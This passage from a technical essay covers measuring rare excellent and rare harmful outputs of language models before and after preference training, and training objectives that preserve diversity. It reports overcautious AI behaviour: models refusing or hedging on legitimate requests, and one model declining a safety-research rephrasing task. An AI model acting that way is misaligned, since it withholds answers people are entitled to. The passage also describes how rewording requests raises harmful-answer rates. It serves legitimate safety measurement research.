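Each sample from $q$ is weighted by $p/q$, so if $q$ gives some harmful answer 5,000 times as often as $p$ does, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/5,000. Suppose $q$ is harmful half the time and all its harmful answers have this weight. Then 500 samples from $q$ contain about 250 harmful answers, and the estimate of $p$'s harmful rate is $(250/5{,}000)/500$, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from $p$ itself would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

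The estimate is right on average, provided that $q$ can produce every harmful answer that $p$ can. But if $q$ hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer that $p$ does produce, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high because a single answer gets a very large weight. The ideal $q$ would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as $p$, but nobody can sample from it without already having solved the problem. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to test most commercial models.

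Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to ordinary questions, and it helped most when the behaviour was rarest.

They could check the estimates only for requests where ordinary sampling had found some harm. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful output is $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too small to confirm with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

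The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and making no attempt to get around refusals. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of harm was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The worst of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

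Even if the other 24 rewordings were completely safe, the average over all 26 versions would be about 1%, roughly 80,000 times the figure for the original wording. A harmful tail that looks negligible for one prompt can therefore be quite large across the ways people would actually phrase the same request.

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small test

Since a few queries carry much of the risk, a developer needs to know how bad the worst query will be among millions that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the elicitation probabilities in a small test, meaning each query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability $p$ into a score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

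$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),\qquad \log\big(\text{share of queries scoring above }\psi\big)\approx a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. Extending the line to a share of $1/n$ gives a forecast for the worst query in $n$. Extreme value theory justifies this extrapolation. It shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line here.

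The line means that $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in $n$. The table applies this to two imaginary models, starting from the worst queries in tests of 100 and 1,000.

| Number of queries | Worst query, model A | Worst query, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 1,600 |
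| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 360 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 110 |

Model B looks ten times worse in a test of 100 queries and equally safe in a test of 1,000, but at a million queries its worst query is about seven times less likely to cause harm. A comparison of models before and after training could reverse in the same way, so it would need to measure how fast the risk grows with the number of queries as well as its level in a small test.

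Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly avoided sampling by computing the exact probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is off by a factor of 10.

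| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method is usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. It tends to err on the safe side, though. It underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

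Forecasts were much more accurate in a more realistic test, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote full answers and a keyword check was used to classify whether they contained useful instructions. The average error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. That test was also easier, since it covered only 10,000 queries and the probabilities were large enough to measure with 100 to 500 answers each.

All these forecasts assume that later queries resemble the ones in the test, but people who want harmful answers change their approach when a model refuses. The experiments also extend to at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

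Two of the four models in the main experiment were base models, the starting points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. This is close to the comparison needed to show how much training reduced the probability of rare harmful outputs. But Jones and colleagues report errors pooled over all four models, because they were testing the forecasts rather than the training.

### Refusals of legitimate requests

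A model can also avoid harm by refusing too much. When it refuses a legitimate request, the user loses the ordinary answers along with any excellent ones. Tests made up only of harmful requests can't detect this, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Angell and colleagues used 313 such requests and didn't count refusals of harmless requests.

Some low toxicity scores reflect a loss of useful text. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, the SFT model was the least toxic, but its continuations fitted the prompts worst and labellers liked them least. Jain and colleagues suspect something similar of the smallest Bloomz model, which had low toxicity but wrote poor continuations averaging 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

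A cautious model can also fail to give a useful answer without refusing outright. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, the preference-trained ones tended to give truthful but uninformative answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, their model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the models hedged partly because labellers had been instructed to reward humility.

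Safety researchers also encounter refusals. Angell and colleagues chose Grok-3 to rephrase the harmful requests because comparable models refused such work more often. Grok-3 still declined four of the 313 requests, all four related to biosecurity. This 1.3% refusal rate comes from a legitimate research task that closely resembles misuse, so it can't be used as an estimate of the rate on everyday requests.

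Small refusal rates matter because most requests are harmless. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a model that wrongly refuses 1% of the others withholds about 10,000 useful answers to prevent at most 100 harmful ones. This may still be worthwhile if the harms are severe enough.

Since refusals vary from sample to sample, repeated sampling should recover some of the lost answers. If a model refuses a legitimate question 95% of the time, 100 attempts have more than a 99% chance of producing at least one answer. But most people ask once and accept the refusal.

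## How to measure both losses in one experiment

Researchers have searched large samples for rare correct answers and for rare harmful ones, but in separate studies and usually on different models. Finding out whether preference training removes both requires searching for both in the same model just before and just after that training. The experiment described here is a proposal that combines parts of published studies, none of which runs the whole design.

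### Models, prompts and scores

The first model is an SFT checkpoint, and the second is the same checkpoint after preference training alone. Olmo 3's public checkpoints include such pairs, and *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) compares checkpoints saved after SFT, DPO and training on verifiable rewards. A third model should start from the same SFT checkpoint and get the same number of extra updates, but through SFT on only the preferred answers. If it loses as many rare answers as the second model, the cause is probably further training on the preferred answers rather than the comparison of preferred with rejected answers.

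The prompts should include problems with a checker, harmful requests, and legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that refusals of legitimate requests count as lost answers. Each model answers every prompt the same number of times, at temperature 1 and with no unlikely tokens excluded. The length limit should be generous, because a short one makes a model that writes at length seem to lack answers it didn't have room to finish. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes between a tenth and a third of the gain from reinforcement learning to problems that the base model never solved but on which it reached the length limit in some attempts.

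For each model, the experiment measures the upper tail $U(\tau)$ and the harmful tail $H(\eta)$ at several thresholds fixed in advance, because the ranking of models can change as the threshold rises. It also plots best-of-k for quality and the matching worst-of-k for harm. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses best-of-N and worst-of-N to compare the answers that good and bad prompts produce, but its worst answers are those of the lowest quality. Low-quality answers aren't necessarily harmful, so harm needs its own scale.

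The experiment should also count the prompts gained and lost, as Yuan and colleagues did in mathematics. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) provide the closest published template in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave models the same number of attempts before and after training on verifiable rewards, up to 16,384 on some tasks, and sorted questions by which of the two models ever succeeded. After training, one 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 48 questions and lost 175. In another comparison, each model solved 12 questions from a language test, but only ten were the same. The same method would work for harmful requests, by counting those that produce at least one harmful answer.

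### How many answers it takes

For a 95% chance of seeing an event of probability $p$ at least once, $(1-p)^n$, the chance that $n$ answers all miss it, has to be 5%. This gives

$$n=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For an event of probability 1 in 10,000, that is 29,956 answers. The same formula gives an upper limit on the event's probability when it never appears in the sample. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700.

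Seeing one event isn't enough to tell whether training made such events rarer. The table gives the approximate number of answers needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

| Aim | Event starts at 1 in 10,000 | Event starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| See it at least once (95% chance) | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Detect that it became ten times rarer | 110,000 | 11 million |
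| Detect that it became half as common | 490,000 | 49 million |

Half a million answers could be 1,000 answers to each of 500 prompts, which is feasible for a small open model. But these figures are based on every answer being independent evidence, and rare events tend to cluster on a few prompts. If all 49 expected successes come from a single problem, they are evidence about that problem only. The error bars should therefore be calculated with the prompt as the unit. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* similarly calculates its uncertainty from its 20 tasks, because its 400 test items reuse them.

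### Judges that err more often than the event occurs

Suppose a judge model never misses a harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million answers with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, it flags all 100 harmful answers and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags are wrong.

In general, if $\theta$ is the true rate, $r$ the share of real cases that the judge catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of answers that it flags is

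$$m=r\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate each day what share of Pinterest views goes to content that breaks the site's rules. They normally report the uncorrected share and apply this correction only when the judge's errors become large enough to matter. When the true rate is 0.1%, about half of all flags are wrong even with a much better judge whose false-positive rate is also 0.1%.

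The correction works only if $f$ is known very precisely. In the example above, halving the real harm rate would lower the flag rate from 1.0099% to 1.0050%. Checking the judge on 10,000 harmless answers would measure $f$ only to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the harm rate. Preference training also changes how answers sound, so $f$ may differ between the two models, and a difference of only 0.005 percentage points would be as large as the drop from halving the harm rate.

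A better method is to have people read every answer the judge flags, which removes the false positives and takes about 10,100 readings instead of a million. This still leaves out the harmful answers that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested model judges on the conversations of automated customer agents, points out that when a judge flags nothing, its output gives no upper limit on the true rate. Reading a sample of unflagged answers is a weak check here. If the judge missed half the harmful answers, people would have to read about 60,000 unflagged answers for a 95% chance of finding even one harmful answer. Mixing a few hundred answers already known to be harmful into the judge's queue would measure how often it misses them with far less reading, though only for kinds of harm that people already know about.

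All of this also applies to a judge looking for excellent outputs. A proof checker has almost no false positives, so mathematics is the natural place to start measuring the loss of rare high-value outputs.

### A cheaper design with fixed texts

Sampling both models until rare answers appear takes a lot of compute, so the experimenter can instead collect those answers from the earlier model alone. This is the SFT checkpoint, or the base model if the question is about all of post-training. The experimenter samples heavily from it, keeps the outputs that a checker or a person verifies as excellent or as harmful, and calculates how probable each of those texts is under the later model. That calculation takes one pass through the later model per text, however rare the text is.

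In principle, the answer is exact. Let $E$ be the set of excellent answers to a prompt, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the models before and after training. If $\pi_0$ gives every answer in $E$ some probability, then

$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_0(E)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid E)}\!\left[\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The average ratio over the collected answers estimates how much more or less likely excellent answers have become. The same calculation on harmful answers estimates how much their likelihood has changed.

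Changes in style can make the estimate badly wrong in practice. Suppose training teaches a model to open 99.9% of its answers with a friendly sentence that the old model never wrote. Every old answer then becomes about 1,000 times less likely, even if the ideas in the answers are as common as before. Small changes also compound, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token becomes 1% less likely, a 1,000-token answer becomes about 23,000 times less likely. The formula still holds, but the new model expresses its excellent ideas in texts that the old model would almost never write, so those texts are missing from any collection of practical size.

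*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that a few stylistic tokens, such as an opening "Sure", are enough to narrow a base model's answers to the range typical of a chat model. When DPO makes preferred answers less likely, Razin and colleagues call the shift benign if the probability moves to answers with similar meanings. Calculating the probabilities of fixed texts doesn't distinguish this benign shift from a real loss.

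Wu and colleagues used this method to score fixed solutions written by two other models. They report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token. On competition problems that only the untrained model could solve, the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning rose from 1.70 to 2.12 after training. On a 1,000-token solution, that difference would make the whole text about $10^{96}$ times less likely. That figure doesn't measure the change in how often the model finds the solution.

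The direction of the change may still be informative, particularly with a comparison. On problems that only the trained model solved, the perplexity of the same writer's reasoning fell from 1.65 to 1.38. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects 15 correct solutions to three problems that only its trained model solved in 4,096 attempts, and finds that the starting model gives these solutions very low probability. A useful control would be ordinary answers by the earlier model, matched for length and style. If excellent answers lose much more probability than the ordinary ones, style is a less likely explanation.

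For harmful outputs, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares the length-adjusted probabilities of harmful and harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful answer was more probable in 25% of 799 pairs before further training, and in about 70% after DPO on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. Comparing two answers within one model cancels much of the effect of style changes common to both. However, it measures only which answer is more probable, not how often the model would write either one.

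### Grouping answers by idea

The more thorough fix is to measure the probability of each idea instead of each text. An idea's probability is the total probability of all the answers that express it, however they are worded.

That requires a rule for when two answers share an idea. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat two correct solutions to a maths problem as different if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem or the point of view they take. Two annotators judging the same pair agreed 80% of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with the final labels 85% of the time. Standard measures did much worse. Rewording two solutions that used the same approach made them score as further apart than solutions that used different approaches.

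In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) have a model summarise the technique in each proof and then group the summaries, so that wordiness and routine calculation don't affect the comparison. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) draws exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each model before counting strategies, because a model with more correct answers would otherwise appear to have more strategies.

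Grouping brings back the cost of sampling, because someone has to see how often the later model produces each idea. A hint could reduce that cost. The experimenter asks the model to solve the problem with a named idea, keeps the answers that use it, and corrects for the hint by importance sampling:

$$\pi(\text{idea}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,\text{hint})}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,\,\text{hint})}\,\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ uses the idea}\}\right]$$

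Each model then writes in its own style with and without the hint, so the ratio should mostly reflect how unlikely the idea is under the model. This step is speculative and untested, and it would fail if the hint made the model write unusually or if the model reached the idea by routes that the hint never produces. It also can't find ideas that are new in the later model, so the collection should include verified answers from both models.

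### What rare-event methods add

Physicists and chemists have long estimated the probability of events too rare to simulate directly. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply their methods to a tiny model that writes children's stories. The method starts from a finished story, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. After many steps, the accepted stories follow a tilted distribution:

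$$p_\lambda(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is a score for the property of interest, and a negative $\lambda$ makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The tilted distribution has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with $\phi$ as the reward and $-\lambda$ as $1/\beta$. The method therefore samples, without any training, from the model that ideal preference training on $\phi$ would produce, and then reverses the tilt to recover the original probabilities.

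Their example was a standard index of how hard a text is to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories would take, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could reach with the same number of tokens. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some of the smallest estimates by about their own size, so they are probably right only to the nearest power of ten. The basic version needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it on commercial models without access to the weights.

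Many of the hardest-to-read stories that it found were nonsense, including one about a character called "Trurururu" in which the syllable repeats more than 50 times. The index rates a very long word as difficult. Searching the upper tail for extreme scores from a quality judge could likewise return many outputs that the judge scored wrongly.

The search also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to the target. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its tests, the story method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues instead adjust a copy of the model's weights to make the event common, then correct the estimate for that change. A yes-or-no test defines the event, and a separate, smoother score guides the search. They tested more than 300 events, some as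 rare as one in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples from the adjusted GPT-2 gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs, on average. That is easily precise enough to detect a thousandfold fall in the probability of a harm after preference training, but not a halving.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents another method that suits the joint design, because one sample can be used to estimate several kinds of rare event. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy unfinished answers from underexplored groups and drop some from crowded ones. It then adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. Every token still comes from the original model,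 so the same weighted sample gives unbiased estimates even for events defined later. When the researchers broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, two methods built around the original definition were about 60% off, while theirs stayed within 15%. In principle, one run could estimate both tails, but it would be efficient only for the tail that guided the copying. The reduction in samples is also modest so far. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best versions needed half as many samples as ordinary sampling, and a version guided only by the toxicity score needed more than twice as many.

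These methods will probably measure harm better than excellence, because dangerous instructions already look dangerous when half-written, while a half-written proof that takes a new approach may look like a failed attempt.

### Weighing the two tails

Whether a change in the tails is good depends on how people use the model. Let $v(y)$ be the value of an answer and $s(y)$ the score that the selector gives it. Let $q$ be the probability that one use does serious harm. Then the value of the best of $k$ answers, as chosen by the selector, and the chance of at least one harm in $N$ uses are

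$$V(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[v(y_{i^*})\big],\quad i^*=\arg\max_{i\le k}s(y_i),\qquad\qquad R(N)=1-(1-q)^N$$

If one serious harm costs $L$, in the same units as $v$, preference training is worth having when the value it loses is smaller than the risk it removes:

$$V_{\text{before}}(k)-V_{\text{after}}(k)\;<\;L\,\big[R_{\text{before}}(N)-R_{\text{after}}(N)\big]$$

Suppose training improves the typical answer, makes brilliant answers ten times rarer, and makes seriously harmful ones 1,000 times rarer. One user of the model is a mathematician who samples 50,000 attempts at a problem and runs them through a proof checker, which discards the failures so that nobody has to read them. The other is a public chat service that gives one answer a day to each of ten million people.

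| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant answer, per attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious harm, per answer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Search: chance of finding the proof | 99.3% | 39% |
| Chat: chance of at least one harm in a day | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| Chat: expected harms in 30 days | 3,000 | 3 |

The mathematician should use the model from before training. Its harmful outputs reach nobody, so $R$ hardly matters, and the trained model would need 500,000 attempts to match the original's chance of success. The chat service should use the trained model. It loses 900 brilliant answers a day, but each would have gone to one person who couldn't check it. The other ten million people get a better typical answer and far less harm.

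Which model is better for search depends on the checker. Suppose a judge replaces the checker, catching every brilliant answer but also flagging 1% of ordinary ones, and one flagged answer is picked at random. The chance that it is the brilliant one is about 1% before training and 0.1% after. With a selector this poor, the trained model's better typical answers probably matter more than its lower chance of yielding a brilliant one. The rule for choosing also matters. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that taking the highest score works well when high scores are scarce, but mostly exploits the reward model's errors when many answers score near the maximum. An experiment should therefore report $V(k)$ for each selector that people would realistically use.

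It also depends on the search being sealed off. If the 50,000 attempts were made by agents that could send messages or change other people's files, the untrained model would have about a 39% chance of doing serious harm during the search.

For the chat service, $R(N)$ stops being useful once it is close to 100%. Over 30 days it is almost 100% before training and still 95% after, although training cuts the expected number of harms by a factor of 1,000. For harms that a society can survive more than once, the expected number $Nq$ is the better measure. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, even a harm with a probability of 1 in 100 million per message would occur about 25 times a day.

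### Judging novelty before its worth is known

The upper tail is harder to measure where no checker exists. Even establishing that an idea is new takes work. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, language models compared correct solutions from trained models with failed ones from their base models and listed the steps found in only one of the two. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs and confirmed fewer than half of these claims. Of ten confirmed steps from the trained models, nine also appeared elsewhere in the base model's samples. Researchers should therefore search many samples from the other model before crediting or blaming training for an idea that seems to be in only one.

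Quality also has no single scale on which to set the threshold $\tau$. Petrov and colleagues measure five properties of proofs and their authors, such as brevity and variety of technique, and consider only one always desirable. A proof that is easy to follow reaches more readers but may rest on less novel ideas. A proof could therefore count as excellent under a threshold based on one of these properties but not under a threshold based on another.

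Carrying out the ideas is the most convincing test, but it is far too slow. The experiment would have to test a random sample from both models, because testing only the top-rated ideas would miss the ones that raters undervalue. If 1 idea in 1,000 were excellent, a sample would need about 3,000 ideas to have a 95% chance of including at least one. In the earlier study by Si and colleagues, carrying out one idea took a researcher over 100 hours. At that rate, 3,000 ideas would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work.

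Testing with ideas already shown to be valuable is more practical. An experimenter could choose discoveries published after a model's training data ended, pose the questions behind them to both checkpoints, and measure how often each produces the idea. The text of the discovery couldn't have been in the training data, and its value would be at least partly known. The test would miss valuable ideas that no person has had yet. To help identify those, the experimenter could store every output from both checkpoints, with labels hidden, and have specialists score them again after several years.

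## Experiments that change the training objective

If the training objective makes rare good answers rarer, a different objective might keep them. Researchers have tried objectives that aim to make all good answers about equally likely, objectives that reward the best of many samples instead of the average, and one that concentrates on the worst samples.

### Making good answers equally likely

At the KL-penalised optimum, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had before training. Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, raises the reward of each good answer by just enough to make up for its rarity. For every answer that scores at least some threshold, the new reward is

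$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $z$ is the anchor, the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model. Substituting $\bar r$ into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every good answer gets the same probability. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In each batch, the algorithm scores the samples, picks the anchor from the good ones, replaces the good samples' rewards, and then trains as usual. An answer 1,000 times rarer than the anchor gets about 0.35 more reward than the anchor at $\beta=0.05$, but only 0.007 more at $\beta=0.001$.

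MARA is better suited to keeping several good answers than to finding exceptional ones. It gives an exceptional answer no more probability than one that barely reaches the threshold. It also equalises the probability of texts rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. An answer that never appears in a batch gets no bonus.

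In the task where a model had to output 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often, while ordinary training nearly always collapsed to one. The results on users' prompts are less clear. When GX-Chen and colleagues tested the trained Qwen3-1.7B models with a second reward model, the scores were 1.32 after ordinary training with GRPO, 1.45 with MARA and 1.60 with a version of MARA that measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The average numbers of distinct kinds of answer were, in the same order, 3.96, 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. Semantic diversity with MARA was no higher than with GRPO and remained below the starting model's. Their summary, that diversity improved with no loss in quality, is right about quality but too strong about diversity.

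Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, corrects for an answer's frequency during training instead of its frequency in the reference model. The algorithm samples a group of answers, sorts them into outcomes, and divides each answer's reward by its outcome's share of the group. Suppose correct answers have a reward of 1, and 12 of 16 samples give one correct answer, two give another and two are wrong. The common correct answer has a share of 0.75, so each copy gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33. The rarer one has a share of 0.125, so each copy gets 8. Both outcomes get 16 in total, so the common one no longer gets a larger update just for being common. To keep training stable, the algorithm sets a minimum share. If the minimum were 0.2, each copy of the rarer answer would get 5 instead of 8.

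Without a KL penalty, training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward prevents collapse among equally good outcomes, but only weakly favors better ones. If a thousand mediocre outcomes each have a reward of 0.1 and one excellent outcome has a reward of 1, the excellent one gets only about 1% of the probability.

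Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which researchers can list every valid hypothesis. They trained Gemma-3 4B with a reward of 1 for any valid hypothesis and counted how many distinct valid hypotheses appeared in its samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
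| Logical rules that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in the number of different correct answers, and lucky wording can't inflate them. But the test counts all valid hypotheses equally, so none of them is exceptional. The comparison also leaves out the starting model, so it can't distinguish hypotheses the method newly made reachable from those GRPO had lost. The causal-graph result is the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum share. With groups of four, the figure was 17.6%, barely above GRPO's.

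Both teams also tested their methods on drug molecule design, with a standard reinforcement learning method called REINVENT as the baseline. On a task that rewards molecules for binding well and being possible to synthesise, GX-Chen and colleagues counted the unique molecules with a reward above 0.85. MARA raised the number from 1,614 to 1,796, a difference well within the variation between runs. Inverse probability scaling raised it from 418 to 1,580. The second gain was much larger, but the final count was about the same as REINVENT's alone in the first experiment. At a lower threshold of 0.80, inverse probability scaling found 7,371 molecules, more than REINVENT found in either study.

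### Reducing the weight of the majority

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace part of the loss of variety to the way preference training handles disagreement. Suppose a fraction $p$ of judges prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so at the optimum

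$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 80% of judges prefer one answer, 20% prefer the other, and $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is $4^{10}$, about a million to one. The trained model then gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

Their method, soft preference learning, splits the KL penalty into its two parts. One part is the entropy $H(\pi)$, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. The other is the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is high when the model gives answers that were unlikely under the reference model. Each part gets its own strength:

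$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ recovers the standard objective. When $\alpha=1$ and two answers start out equally likely, the model reproduces the 80–20 split. The DPO version changes one term of the loss, multiplying the trained model's log-probabilities by $\alpha$ and the reference model's by $\beta$.

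A model should reproduce the split if judges disagree because their tastes differ, since the minority's answer is then worth keeping, but if one judge in five made a mistake, favouring the majority removes errors. Slocum and colleagues note that people disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, probably often by mistake, and that quality fell when the researchers made $\alpha$ large.

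At the optimum, the new model is the standard one with every answer's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and then rescaled. Slocum and colleagues call the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ a global temperature because it flattens the distribution over whole answers, without changing their ranking. At a global temperature of 1.2, an answer that was a million times less likely than the most likely one is only 100,000 times less likely. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, so unlikely tokens accumulate and the text soon becomes gibberish.

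The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained on a large preference dataset after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model generated 128 answers to each maths problem, and the table gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | DPO at temperature 1.1, 128 attempts | Soft preference learning at 1.1, 128 attempts |
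|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1.4% | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| GSM8K, medium | 9.0% | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| MATH, hard | 0.9% | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% |
| MATH, medium | 5.4% | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% |

On the hard problems, the softer objective did only slightly worse than standard DPO on the first attempt and found more solutions in 128 attempts. A global temperature of 1.2 did better on the hard MATH problems, with 31.9%. On the medium problems, standard DPO was still ahead after 128 attempts. This resembles the bell-curve example, in which a narrower spread around a higher average produces more successes until the threshold for success is high enough.

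This is some of the most direct evidence that the standard preference objective reduces rare successes, because the compared models differ only in the objective. The changes to the objective were also mild, since an 80–20 preference still becomes about 100,000 to one at a global temperature of 1.2. However, each group contains at most 200 problems, and sampling from the DPO model at a slightly higher temperature recovered a good part of the gain. When the researchers also excluded tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and soft preference learning did best on the hard MATH problems. They did not run the same test on the SFT model, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPO made rare solutions rarer than they were before preference training.

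### Comparing rare good answers with common poor ones

DPO trains on pairs, so another way to change what it favours is to choose different pairs. Developers often sample many answers, score them with a reward model, and train on the best against the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change the selection:

1. Sample a pool of answers to each prompt and score them with a reward model.
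2. Put the answers near the top of the range of scores in one group, and those near the bottom in another.
3. Take the most unusual answer from the top group as the preferred one.
4. Take the most ordinary answer from the bottom group as the rejected one.

An answer counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses words that are rare in the pool, or if a judge model picks it as different. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the top group covers the highest 30% of the range, an unusual answer scoring 0.72 could be preferred to a familiar one scoring 0.98. The method therefore favours rare answers that are good enough. It directly favours the best answer only if that answer is also the most unusual in its group.

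Using a common answer as the rejected one should also reduce the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe, which is strongest when training lowers the probability of an answer that was already unlikely.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Before further training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Over 10,000 attempts, an average of 24.1% of the values in its valid answers were distinct. Training with DPO on freshly sampled answers cut this share to 8.5%, while Diverse Preference Optimization raised it to 54.1%. The paper describes the gap between the two trained models as 45.6% more diversity, but that figure is in percentage points. The share was over six times as high with Diverse Preference Optimization as with DPO.

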